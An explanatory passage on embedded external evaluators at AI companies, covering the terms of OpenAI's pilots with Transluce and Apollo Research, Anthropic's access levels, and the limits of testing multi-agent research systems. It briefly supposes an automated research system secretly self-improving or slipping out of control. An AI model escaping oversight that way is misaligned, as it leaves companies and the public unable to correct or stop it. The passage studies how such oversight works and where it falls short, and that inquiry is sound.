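The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety promises, which was one of the main purposes of the original proposal. He welcomes the work and thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators, but he doesn't think this amounts to employee-level access, since the projects are short and the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat. The three employees whom OpenAI had fired agreed, and saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni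 recalled that auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left.

Under the pilot described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can't publish results on models that the company never releases. This limit is especially relevant to secret self-improvement because outsiders know least about unreleased models.

Apollo's terms are better in one respect. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research insists on its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learned from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can announce the refusal.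 Readers would then know that OpenAI had declined to confirm something its employees had said, though not what they had said.

Some agreements limit evaluators' freedom to publish. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, started at that level.

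Even with better access, evaluators would still have to rely on weak tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside a test's specific settings. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says that assessments become less accurate as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. Companies that automate research with thousands of agents are the hardest to assess, so a favourable report from an embedded evaluator would be moderate evidence of safety at best.

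An evaluator also has no power to stop the research. If METR found that Anthropic's research system was slipping out of control, it could warn the company and publish its findings with any required redactions, but the company would decide what to do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes writing embedded evaluators into law, along with independent audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. President Trump has praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Until legislators act, companies can narrow or end their arrangements with evaluators.
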